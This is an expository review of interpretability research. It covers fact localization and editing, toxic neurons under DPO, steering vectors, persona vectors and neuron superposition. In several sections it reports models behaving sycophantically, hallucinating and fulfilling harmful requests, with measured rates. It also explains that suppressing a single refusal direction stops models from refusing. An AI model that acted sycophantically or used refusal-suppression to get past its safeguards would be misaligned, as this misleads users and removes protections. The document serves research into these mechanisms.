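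### Where a fact is and where to edit it

To test whether they have found where a model stores a fact, researchers often edit the model at that location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this test is valid, using two methods that Meng and others introduced in 2022.

Causal tracing, the method for finding a fact, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the first, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers that probability to 0.001. The third keeps the noise but restores the feed-forward outputs from the first run at one token in a few neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers.

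A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about the fact. The editing method, ROME, changes W_down in one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early layers.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places there. Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts and found a correlation of −0.13 between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of the edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

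These figures overstate the case somewhat, because ROME left little variation to explain. Its average success score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

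Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this could happen, in which an intervention activates a pathway that normally has no effect on the output. A successful edit shows that a component can change the answer, but not that the unmodified model gets its answer from there. The same limit applies to the 34.4 percent success rate for knowledge neurons.

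Hase and colleagues still think tracing gives information about where a model carries a fact. For instance, tracing drew attention to the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better at that token than at others.

It is also unclear whether these edits change facts in the ordinary sense. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that the capital of Canada is Rome, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". The second result is stronger evidence against the edits changing facts. A model might store a country's capital separately from which country a city is the capital of, in which case even a perfectly placed edit to one would not change the other, but it's harder to see why knowledge about toothaches should depend on the word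 for them.

### Weaker versions of the claim

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) weakened the claim in *Knowledge Localization*, arguing that the neurons belong more to a particular wording of a question than to the fact. For each fact, they found the neurons for several wordings and calculated the share that appeared for more than one wording. In Llama-3-8B, 77 percent of facts fell below their threshold for consistency with all three search methods. Even among the facts above it, the average share was only 0.16 with the original method, so most of their neurons appeared for just one wording. The original procedure would not have revealed this, because it discarded neurons that were not shared across wordings.

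Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact scored 0.34 for success on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on the others to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen, Cao and colleagues propose that attention selects which neurons to use for each wording. Their proposal keeps a role for knowledge neurons but drops the idea that each fact has a fixed set of them.

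Others looked for neurons involved in a whole relation, such as "is the chief executive of". In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected 3,000 units for each of 12 relations in Llama-2. They counted the outputs of all three feed-forward matrices, so not all of these units are neurons in the usual sense. For most relations, zeroing a relation's units lowered accuracy on that relation, even for facts about new subjects, while zeroing 3,000 random units had little effect. But accuracy almost never fell to zero, and it sometimes rose on other relations.

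In 2026, three of the same researchers and a new colleague re-examined these results in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner et al., 2026). They found that the results depend on which internal signal researchers use to identify the neurons and on how the relation is defined. There was no strong set of neurons for the relation between products and companies, but ablation worked much better when they narrowed the relation to cars and their makers. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) also found that results depend on the method. It ranked neurons by statistical association and by the effect of ablation, and the two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

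The best recent evidence for localization comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), which searched for "entity cells", single neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organization however the prompt describes it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 candidates passed a suppression test. For example, multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 removed most of the model's recall about Obama and almost none about Trump. Multiplying by −3 is a stronger intervention than removing the neuron, because it reverses and triples the neuron's output.

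Yona and colleagues then replaced names with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated one cell at that token. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3 percent of 109 questions, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's cell. That comparison is a good control, and identifying X seems to be enough for the model to retrieve the answer from elsewhere in the network. However, the test included only cells that had passed the suppression test and questions that the model could already answer, and they tuned the strength of the intervention for each entity. The evidence was weaker in the other six models.

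An entity cell also has a different role from a knowledge neuron. It seems to identify the subject so that other parts of the model can retrieve facts about it. This is evidence that one step in recalling a fact is localized for some well-known subjects.

### Toxic neurons

The second case concerns Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on human preferences. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. If π is the probability that the model now gives a continuation and π₀ is the probability that it gave before training, DPO changes the weights to increase

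log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

For example, doubling the probability of a polite continuation and halving that of a rude one raises this quantity from 0 to log 4. Because DPO compares the model with a copy from before the training, it tends to make only small changes to the weights.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They first trained a probe to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, then found the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

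DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons' output vectors, but it made the neurons less active. Lee and colleagues explain that many tiny weight changes in earlier layers add up to an offset that moves the residual stream away from the region that activates these neurons. To test this, they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten in the trained model. The model's toxicity score returned to 0.458, so the neurons could still produce toxic text.

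The test does not show that DPO works by reducing the activity of those neurons, because amplifying them tenfold might make the model toxic again even if DPO had reduced toxicity in another way.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the route directly. They took each model before DPO, set the activations of 256 toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and left everything else alone. If DPO works mainly by quieting these neurons, this should reproduce most of the fall in toxicity. It did not do so in any of the four models:

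| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | With 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest came from small changes spread across the network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is roughly its activation multiplied by how far its output vector points in the toxic direction. Both numbers can be negative, so there are four ways for a small change in activation to reduce toxicity (the numbers are invented):

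| Alignment with toxicity | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.20, then 0.18 | +0.10, then +0.09 |
| +0.5 | −0.20, then −0.22 | −0.10, then −0.11 |
| −0.5 | 0.20, then 0.22 | −0.10, then −0.11 |
| −0.5 | −0.20, then −0.18 | +0.10, then +0.09 |

Lee and colleagues considered only neurons like the one in the first row. When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups, they reproduced 85 to 121 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

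That result is less impressive than it sounds because the four groups together include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which in Llama-3.1-8B is 239,460 neurons, or about half of the total. Patching could outperform DPO because it left out the other half, which moved toward toxicity. The study did not search for the smallest set of neurons that would reproduce the effect, so it does not show how widely the mechanism is spread.

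In Llama, the first group alone contains about 61,000 neurons, and patching all of them reproduced only 3 percent of the reduction. Quieting toxic neurons therefore explains very little in that model, even with a very generous definition of "toxic neuron". In GPT-2 Medium, the model in the original study, the group has about 4,000 neurons and accounts for 41 percent of the reduction, so the original explanation fits that model better but is still incomplete.

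Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, also co-wrote the later study that corrected it. DPO does leave the toxic neurons' output vectors almost unchanged and work through many small adjustments, as the original study claimed. But the original study was wrong that these adjustments reduce toxicity mainly by making the toxic neurons less active.

### Why the share of an effect matters

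It is easy to show that an intervention has some effect. With enough prompts, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, and researchers can make most effects larger by intervening more strongly. In the original study, subtracting one toxic vector from GPT-2 Medium achieved about 60 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, but the researchers chose how much of the vector to subtract. In another study, setting 256 toxic neurons to the values DPO actually gave them achieved 24 percent, which measures how much of DPO's reduction came from those neurons. The studies used different toxicity classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

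Measuring the share also makes a claim easier to refute. If toxic neurons account for 2.5 percent of DPO's effect, the claim that DPO works mainly through them is false, though they do contribute.

Researchers need to report the size of the set alongside the share, since patching half the network will reproduce almost anything. Shares for different sets may not add up to 100 percent, because neurons interact. When researchers remove neurons instead of patching them, other components may compensate, which can make the share look too small.

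### Hallucination and sycophancy neurons

Neither case is evidence against using neurons for detection, and neither shows that broad behaviors must be harder to localize than single facts. The same mechanism might determine whether a model attempts an answer across thousands of questions, and a few neurons might strongly influence it, much as BERT's plural neuron affects many different words.

The newer claims differ greatly in how much of a behavior they explain. In Nguyen's replication, setting the H-neurons to zero removed less than 3 percent of the model's compliance with misleading passages. Patching four opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B stopped the model from agreeing with the user on 86.5 percent of the questions where the user's opinion had changed its answer. These experiments measure different things, but the opinion heads look much more like a main mechanism of sycophancy than the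 H-neurons do of compliance.

Later summaries also overstate some of these results. Vaddi and Vaddi write that suppressing knowledge neurons prevents a model from expressing a fact, although suppression lowered the fact's probability by an average of 29 percent. They also write that scaling H-neurons changes hallucination rates, but the original experiment measured compliance.

Yang and colleagues' test would work for H-neurons too. A researcher could train a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, then set only the H-neurons in the original model to their values in the trained model. Comparing the drop in false answers from this change with the drop from training would show how much of the improvement depends on those neurons.

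## Does steering along one direction show that the direction controls the behavior?

Many researchers change a broad behavior by steering the residual stream along a single direction instead of scaling selected neurons. They have reported directions for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. A single direction is not necessarily a smaller mechanism than 35 neurons, because it can combine the outputs of any number of neurons. A model may also respond to steering along a direction that it does not use when unsteered.

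### What goes into a direction

The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means, which Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, compute over every token of the responses:

v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

The researcher then steers by replacing h with h + αv, usually at one layer and every token.

The vector v includes every average difference between the two sets of responses. If the sycophantic examples are also longer and more enthusiastic, v will partly be a direction for length and enthusiasm. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a "happiness" vector that also made a model comply with harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a direction for unsafe replies into simpler parts, some of which were related to refusing.

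The number of neurons behind v can be very large. The residual stream is the sum of what all the earlier layers have added, so a difference between two average streams is also a sum. Apart from some rescaling, it is

v = Δz₁w₁ + Δz₂w₂ + Δz₃w₃ + … + differences from attention and from the tokens themselves

where Δzⱼ is the change in neuron j's average activation between the two sets and wⱼ is its fixed output vector. Halfway through Gemma 3 4B, 174,080 feed-forward neurons have already added to the stream, and each one whose average activation differs contributes to v. A difference of 10 units along v could come from five neurons that contribute 2 units each or from 10,000 neurons that contribute 0.001 each. The vector would be the same in both cases, and steering with it would have the same effect.

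Adding αv to the residual stream also affects many neurons in later layers. Each of these neurons takes the dot product of the stream with its weights, so its input changes unless its weights are exactly perpendicular to v. Evidence that one direction controls a behavior is therefore not evidence that only a few neurons do.

A direction that controls a behavior may also be only one of several that affect it. Arditi and others (2024) reported that a single direction mediates refusal of harmful requests. But if a model refused only when two independent signals were both strong, suppressing either one would stop the refusals, so an experiment on one signal would succeed even though refusal depended on both. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) compared refusal directions from different depths of the same model. The directions were very similar in the layers where refusal was strongest,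 but they shifted gradually with depth. Vu and Nguyen used this variation to define a plane and found that different positions in it produced different kinds of reply, including outright refusals and offers of a harmless alternative. One direction may therefore summarize refusal well without capturing all of it.

### Persona vectors

The best-known directions for sycophancy and hallucination are the persona vectors that Anthropic researchers and others introduced in 2025. Their method uses a written description of a trait to generate responses with and without it, then takes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both vectors with this method in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Subtracting the vectors while the models wrote lowered the trait scores from between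 4 and 34 percent to below 6 percent in every case. Some of the reductions were necessarily small because the scores were already low. The replies stayed coherent except in Llama, where strong steering against hallucination lowered the coherence score to 40 percent.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 behaviors, from using double spaces to imitating Marie Curie. Hallucination and sycophancy were among the easiest to increase. The hallucination score was over 60 points higher, out of 100, with steering than with a prompt describing the behavior. For imitating public figures, the average score was 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with a prompt. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life.

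Some of the rise in hallucination may have occurred because steering made the replies worse in general. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all steered replies, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and relevance to the question fell by nearly half. A model that produces incoherent, off-topic replies will make many false statements even if it has no particular tendency to invent facts.

These experiments show that steering can change both behaviors. Whether the vectors are specific to them is less clear. Tang and colleagues also tested "preventative steering", in which a developer adds the vector while training the model on examples of the trait and removes it afterwards. Since the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights should have less need to learn it. With the hallucination vector, the main effect was on refusal:

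| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, without and with the vector | Hallucination score with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0%, then 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3%, then 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2%, then 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the change in refusal came at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96 percent. Steering probably caused part of this change by restoring refusal that training on hallucinated answers had weakened. In Llama, the rate of harmful compliance was 61 percent after that training and 8 percent after training on sycophantic answers.

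This result gives some support to Gao and colleagues' idea that hallucination and compliance with harmful requests have a common source, since training a model to invent answers also made it refuse less. But Tang and colleagues did not add a random vector during training for comparison. Almost any vector of the same size might have interfered with the training and preserved some of the model's refusals.

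### Different directions with the same effect

Sycophancy has no unique steering direction, according to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and compared it with vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge. Each role vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual self. No examples of sycophancy were used to make the role vectors, although the researchers did use such examples to choose how strongly to steer.

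The test consisted of philosophical questions on which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two positions. The researchers measured

log P(the user's position) − log P(the other position)

and recorded how far steering lowered it. On average, the vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate achieved 68 percent of the targeted vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent in Qwen 3 32B. Yet they were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with a cosine similarity always between −0.17 and 0.17.

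Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, the change in a score is roughly the dot product of the push with a vector g that describes how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. If g is (1, 1, 0), then pushes of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but each raises the score by 1. A residual stream has thousands of coordinates, so there can be many such vectors. Kelkar and colleagues rightly add that the role vectors may still act through the same later mechanism as the targeted vector, as both pushes do in this example.

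A vector's name is also a poor guide to its effect. Steering toward agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Steering toward the Scientist or Contrarian role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from either role.

In Gemma, the Skeptic vector lowered the rate of sycophantic choices by 9.6 points, from about 60 percent to about 50 percent, which a model would also reach by choosing at random. The researchers checked whether steering made Qwen disagree with everything. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen still gave the right facts in response to all 16 true and false claims they tried, which is reassuring, though the test was small.

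### Why steering fails on some prompts

Steering can increase a behavior on average and still fail on many individual questions. If it raises the score of the desired answer by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest, the average gain is 1.5. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of answers for each, and tested them on 500 other questions per behavior. Steering made the intended answer less likely on roughly a third of all the questions. The share ranged from 3 percent for some behaviors to 50 percent for others.

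Two properties of the training activations predicted which vectors would be reliable. One was agreement among the examples. Each pair of answers gives its own difference vector, and steering worked better when these pointed in similar directions. The other was how well the two sets of activations separate along v, compared with their spread:

d′ = |mean with behavior − mean without| / √[(variance with + variance without) / 2]

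Suppose the means of the two sets are 2 units apart. If the standard deviation in each set is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 4, d′ is 0.5 and they mostly overlap. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the model's representation of a behavior.

Bas and Novak seem to have found the opposite. Across their 50 behaviors, the separation between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in steering success (R² = 0.002). But they used the raw gap between the means, which would be 2 in both of the cases above. They also describe this gap once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which they measured. If they measured trait scores, the result is not about activations.

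Their measure of success is also a problem. They used the average trait score of the steered replies rather than the change from unsteered replies, so a behavior the model already shows would count as easy to steer. They also tried a wide range of steering strengths (α) and found that trait scores first rise with α, then fall as the text breaks down. Braun's evidence that separation matters is therefore more convincing, though it comes from one older model that only had to choose between two answers.

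A direction that predicts a behavior well may not control it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. The probes were about equally accurate in OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. In OLMo, steering along the probe's direction raised and lowered the share of such events as intended. In Gemma, weak steering had no clear effect, while stronger steering either way lowered the share and left most of the stories incoherent.

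A behavior can also have more than one reliable steering vector. Braun made vectors for the same behaviors using seven different formats of training prompt. Some pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, but no format was clearly better than the others, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the rest. How well steering works seems to depend more on the behavior than on the exact vector.

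### Steering in random directions

If a random vector of the same length changes the behavior as much as the learned one, the effect is probably a general disturbance. Researchers have reported quite different results from this test:

| Study and measure | Random direction | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and Nguyen: refusal in six models | Little or no effect in five | Large changes in most |
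| Kelkar and colleagues: sycophancy score, Gemma 2 27B | −0.15 on average | 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations below the random average |
| Kelkar and colleagues: sycophancy score, Qwen 3 32B | −0.76 on average | 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations below the random average |
| Jung and colleagues: share of social events, OLMo | −6.6 and −7.8 points at the two highest strengths | 17 to 33 points in the intended direction |

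Vu and Nguyen used a random plane in their test, because their method rotates activations within a plane. Kelkar and colleagues used ten random vectors for each model, and Jung and colleagues used one.

Steering along a random direction should usually have little effect, because two random vectors with k coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√k. In Llama-3.1-8B, k is 4,096, so only about 1/64 of a random steering vector's length lies along any particular direction that matters for the behavior. Making the vector longer increases this component, but also moves the activations away from the values that later layers normally receive. Consistent with this, Jung and colleagues' random vector had an effect of only about 3 points or less at the lower strengths.

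How small an effect a study can detect also depends on how it measures the behavior. Vu and Nguyen counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a small change in the model's internal scores would often leave that phrase in place. Jung and colleagues averaged the share of social events over 100 stories per condition, which can reveal a much smaller shift.

Models also differ in how sensitive they are to any disturbance. The direction clearly mattered in Gemma, but in Qwen even random vectors reduced sycophancy on average, though their effects varied widely. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction from both the targeted vector and the role vectors in Qwen may be nonspecific.

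Random directions did much better in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, by Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), once the strength of steering could change from token to token. The method replaces the fixed α with

α = c · h + b

where h is the current activation and the researchers train c and b separately for each layer. They tested it on 11 tasks, such as solving math problems step by step or translating a sentence without an instruction to do so. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B were typical of the larger models:

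| Direction | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples of the concept | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Random | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| First coordinate of the residual stream | 19.3% | 67.2% |

Random directions still performed worse than learned ones on average, but they were competitive on six of the 11 tasks. This conflicts less with the other studies than it appears to, because c and b, which determine when and how strongly to steer, contain about 131,000 trained numbers over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. As long as later layers respond to the random vector, training can find when and how strongly to steer along it to produce the right text. Similarly, fine-tuning can correct an error using a neuron that did not help cause it. Good results from adaptive steering are therefore evidence about the trained strengths and provide little evidence about the direction.

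Hsu and colleagues describe the last row of the table as steering "a single neuron" in each layer, but the unit is a coordinate of the residual stream, not a feed-forward neuron. Other coordinates worked about as well, so the result is not evidence that this one had any special connection with the tasks.

The same study shows that directions can control a behavior without detecting it well. Hsu and colleagues took the directions learned by two standard fine-tuning methods and used them as probes. Both methods were good at changing the models' behavior, but their directions detected the relevant concept with only 68 to 74 percent accuracy, averaged over layers and tasks. Random directions reached 66 to 68 percent, and the directions learned from labeled examples reached 93 to 97 percent.

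### A route the model does not use

A harder problem is that a direction that beats random directions may still change the output through a route that has no role in the unmodified model. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem for activation patching. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a model that has only three coordinates.

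Suppose that the user states an opinion in prompt A but not in prompt B, and that an output of 1 means the model agrees. The activations are (2, 0, 1) on A and (0, 0, 0) on B. The output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so it is 1 on A and 0 on B. The first coordinate records the opinion, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the output, but it is zero on both prompts, so the third makes the model agree on A.

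Now suppose a researcher proposes the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate. The activation along v is √2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, so v distinguishes the prompts. Patching A's activation along v into B adds √2 × v = (1, 1, 0), and removing it from A subtracts the same vector.

| Intervention | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, none | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
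| Prompt B, none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt B, patch v from A | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Prompt A, remove v | (1, −1, 1) | 0 |
| Prompt B, patch only the first coordinate from A | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt B, patch only the second coordinate from A | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt B, patch only the third coordinate from A | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Adding v makes the model agree and removing it makes the model stop, but both interventions work by setting the second coordinate to a value it never has on either prompt. They therefore don't establish that v is sufficient or necessary for the behavior. The patch copies information from the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the model's output, to the second, which the model had not been using. Patching the coordinates separately reveals the problem, because neither half of v has any effect alone. This is harder in a real model because nobody knows in advance how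 to divide a direction into its used and unused parts.

The difference in means, here (2, 0, 1), would avoid this particular error. It includes the third coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and adding it to B with α = 1 reproduces the natural activations of A. The risk is greater for researchers who search for the direction with the largest effect, because they can end up selecting one that works through a route the model doesn't normally use.

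Even when the steering direction is the difference in means, steering too strongly can activate neurons that neither prompt activates. Suppose a later neuron responds only when the first coordinate is above 3. It is inactive on both prompts, but steering B with α = 2 raises the first coordinate to 4 and activates it. Part of the change in behavior would then come from a neuron that played no part in the original difference between the prompts.

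Testing only a few prompts can also lead researchers to wrongly dismiss a route as unused. For example, the second coordinate might become active only when a user repeats an opinion several times. Patching v would then have revealed a real mechanism of sycophancy that does not operate on prompt A.

Experiments that only measure the steered model's replies can't easily show whether persona vectors act through routes the model doesn't normally use. Patching only the natural signal along a direction is more informative. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this for their sycophancy direction and found that the signal explained less than a third of the difference in behavior, although steering along it worked well.

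## Can a neuron that serves many functions be said to cause one behavior?

An intervention can give misleading results even when it acts only through neurons that the model normally uses, because the same neurons may contribute to several behaviors. In Qwen3.5-2B, for example, neurons that made the model give in to users also helped it correct users' mistakes. If most neurons are like this, a name such as "hallucination neuron" may describe only the function a researcher happened to measure.

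### How two neurons can store three features

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. One possible cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active together, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

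Three features are easier to follow by hand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give an example with three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The two coordinates are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. If only feature 2 is active, the dot products are −1/2, 1 and −1/2, so the network reads 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. This works perfectly as long as only one feature is active at a time. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activations as when no feature is active.

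Now suppose a researcher deletes neuron 1 by setting the first coordinate to zero. This erases feature 1. It also removes a quarter of the squared length of features 2 and 3, since (−1/2)² = 1/4. The table shows how strongly the network reads each feature when only that feature is active:

| Active feature | No intervention | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 1 tripled | Neuron 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
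| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25, with a false reading of 0.25 for feature 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25, with a false reading of 0.25 for feature 2 |

The other two features account for a third of the squared length that neuron 1 carries. A researcher who tested only feature 1 would miss this. They would find that feature 1 depends entirely on neuron 1, and might naturally call neuron 1 "the neuron for feature 1".

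Tripling neuron 1's activation strengthens all three features, even though they share only that neuron. Multiplying the activation by α gives a reading of α for feature 1 and 3/4 + α/4 for each of the others. Above α = 3, feature 2 also begins to register as feature 3, an error that the unmodified network never makes when one feature is active. So when several behaviors change together, that alone does not show that they share a common factor, and strong amplification can introduce new errors.

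A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can store two features in two neurons, with the features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although each feature could have had its own neuron. Nobody has measured how much superposition and this kind of misalignment each contribute to polysemanticity in trained models. The distinction matters little for ablation, because deleting either neuron would remove half the squared length of each feature.

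### How common are mixed neurons?

Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with one clear meaning were rare in large language models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*NeuronScope*, 2026) tried to count each neuron's meanings. They used language models to describe the texts that most activated each neuron, split the descriptions into single conditions and group similar conditions. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

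These counts depend on how finely the procedure divides concepts. People can also find patterns where there is little to explain. In an older experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, annotators found a pattern in the top examples for 80 percent of the coordinates of BERT's sentence representations, but also for 82 percent of random directions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another problem: measures of superposition don't separate shared words from shared features. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks might simply be responding to the word "bank". In small models such as GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1 percent of the feed-forward neurons in any layer clearly distinguished the senses of a word.

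Some neurons are quite specific. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched across separately trained models for pairs of neurons that responded most like each other. In language models, these shared neurons were more selective in larger models, as measured by how strongly their output vectors favored a small set of tokens. One of them almost perfectly distinguished JavaScript from other languages in a collection of code. But a tenfold increase in the number of neurons produced only about three to five times as many shared neurons, and the other neurons showed little selectivity at any model size. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) also found that a substantial fraction of active neurons in trained feed-forward networks respond mainly to one cluster of inputs.

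Most, but not all, neurons in language models therefore seem to be mixed. None of these studies examined the H-neurons, so their specificity has to be tested directly.

### Why four kinds of compliance might rise together

When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give way to pushback and answer harmful requests. They interpret this as a general tendency to comply. At least three other explanations could produce a similar pattern:

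| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A shared compliance factor | More compliance in new situations of the same kind, with little change elsewhere | Unrelated tasks, such as translation or arithmetic |
| Several unrelated functions in the same neurons | Different neurons drive different effects, and some unrelated tasks also change | Scaling neurons one at a time and comparing their effects |
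| A change in confidence or fluency | Changes in hedging, length or certainty even when there is nothing to comply with | Neutral questions, and tests where confidence and compliance have opposite effects |
| Activations outside their normal range | Irregular effects, mostly at high α, and worse performance in general | General capability tests, and scaling only within the range seen on ordinary text |

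The pushback test helps separate compliance from confidence. A more confident model should be more likely to answer a question with a false premise, but less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" A less confident model should do the reverse. In the original study, compliance generally rose on both tests, which is evidence against a simple change in confidence.

Fluency is harder to rule out. A model with a stronger tendency to continue text smoothly might accept the premise of a question and also apologize when a user objects. In Nguyen's replication, amplifying the neurons shortened the disclaimers before harmful answers, which looks at least partly like a change in style. Asking neutral questions and measuring the length and hedging of the answers would show whether the same change occurs without pressure to comply.

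If the neurons served several unrelated functions, we would have no particular reason to expect all four effects to go in the same direction. Strengthening a feature that checks facts, for instance, should make a model less compliant. If each effect were equally likely to go up or down, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. Their agreement is only weak evidence for a shared factor, because the researchers chose the neurons for their association with false answers, and the two directions may not have been equally likely.

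A better test would measure each neuron's effect on all four kinds of prompt. If there is a shared factor, the neurons that most increase acceptance of false premises should also most increase compliance with harmful requests. If the functions are unrelated, ranking the neurons by each of these effects could give quite different orders. One neuron would rarely change a model's final answer, so the researcher would have to measure small changes in the probabilities of possible answers. A correlation between the rankings would support a shared factor but not prove it, because a single neuron can have several functions.

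Gao and colleagues suggest that compliance temporarily falls at some values of α because strong amplification may push a model's internal features outside their normal range. The same effect could also explain some of the rises in compliance.

The four tests cannot distinguish a stronger tendency to comply from general damage, because general damage could also raise the compliance rate on all of them. Testing the model on a harmless but demanding instruction, such as answering in exactly 40 words of French, would separate the two. Performance should stay the same or improve if the model has become more compliant, and should get worse if the model is damaged.

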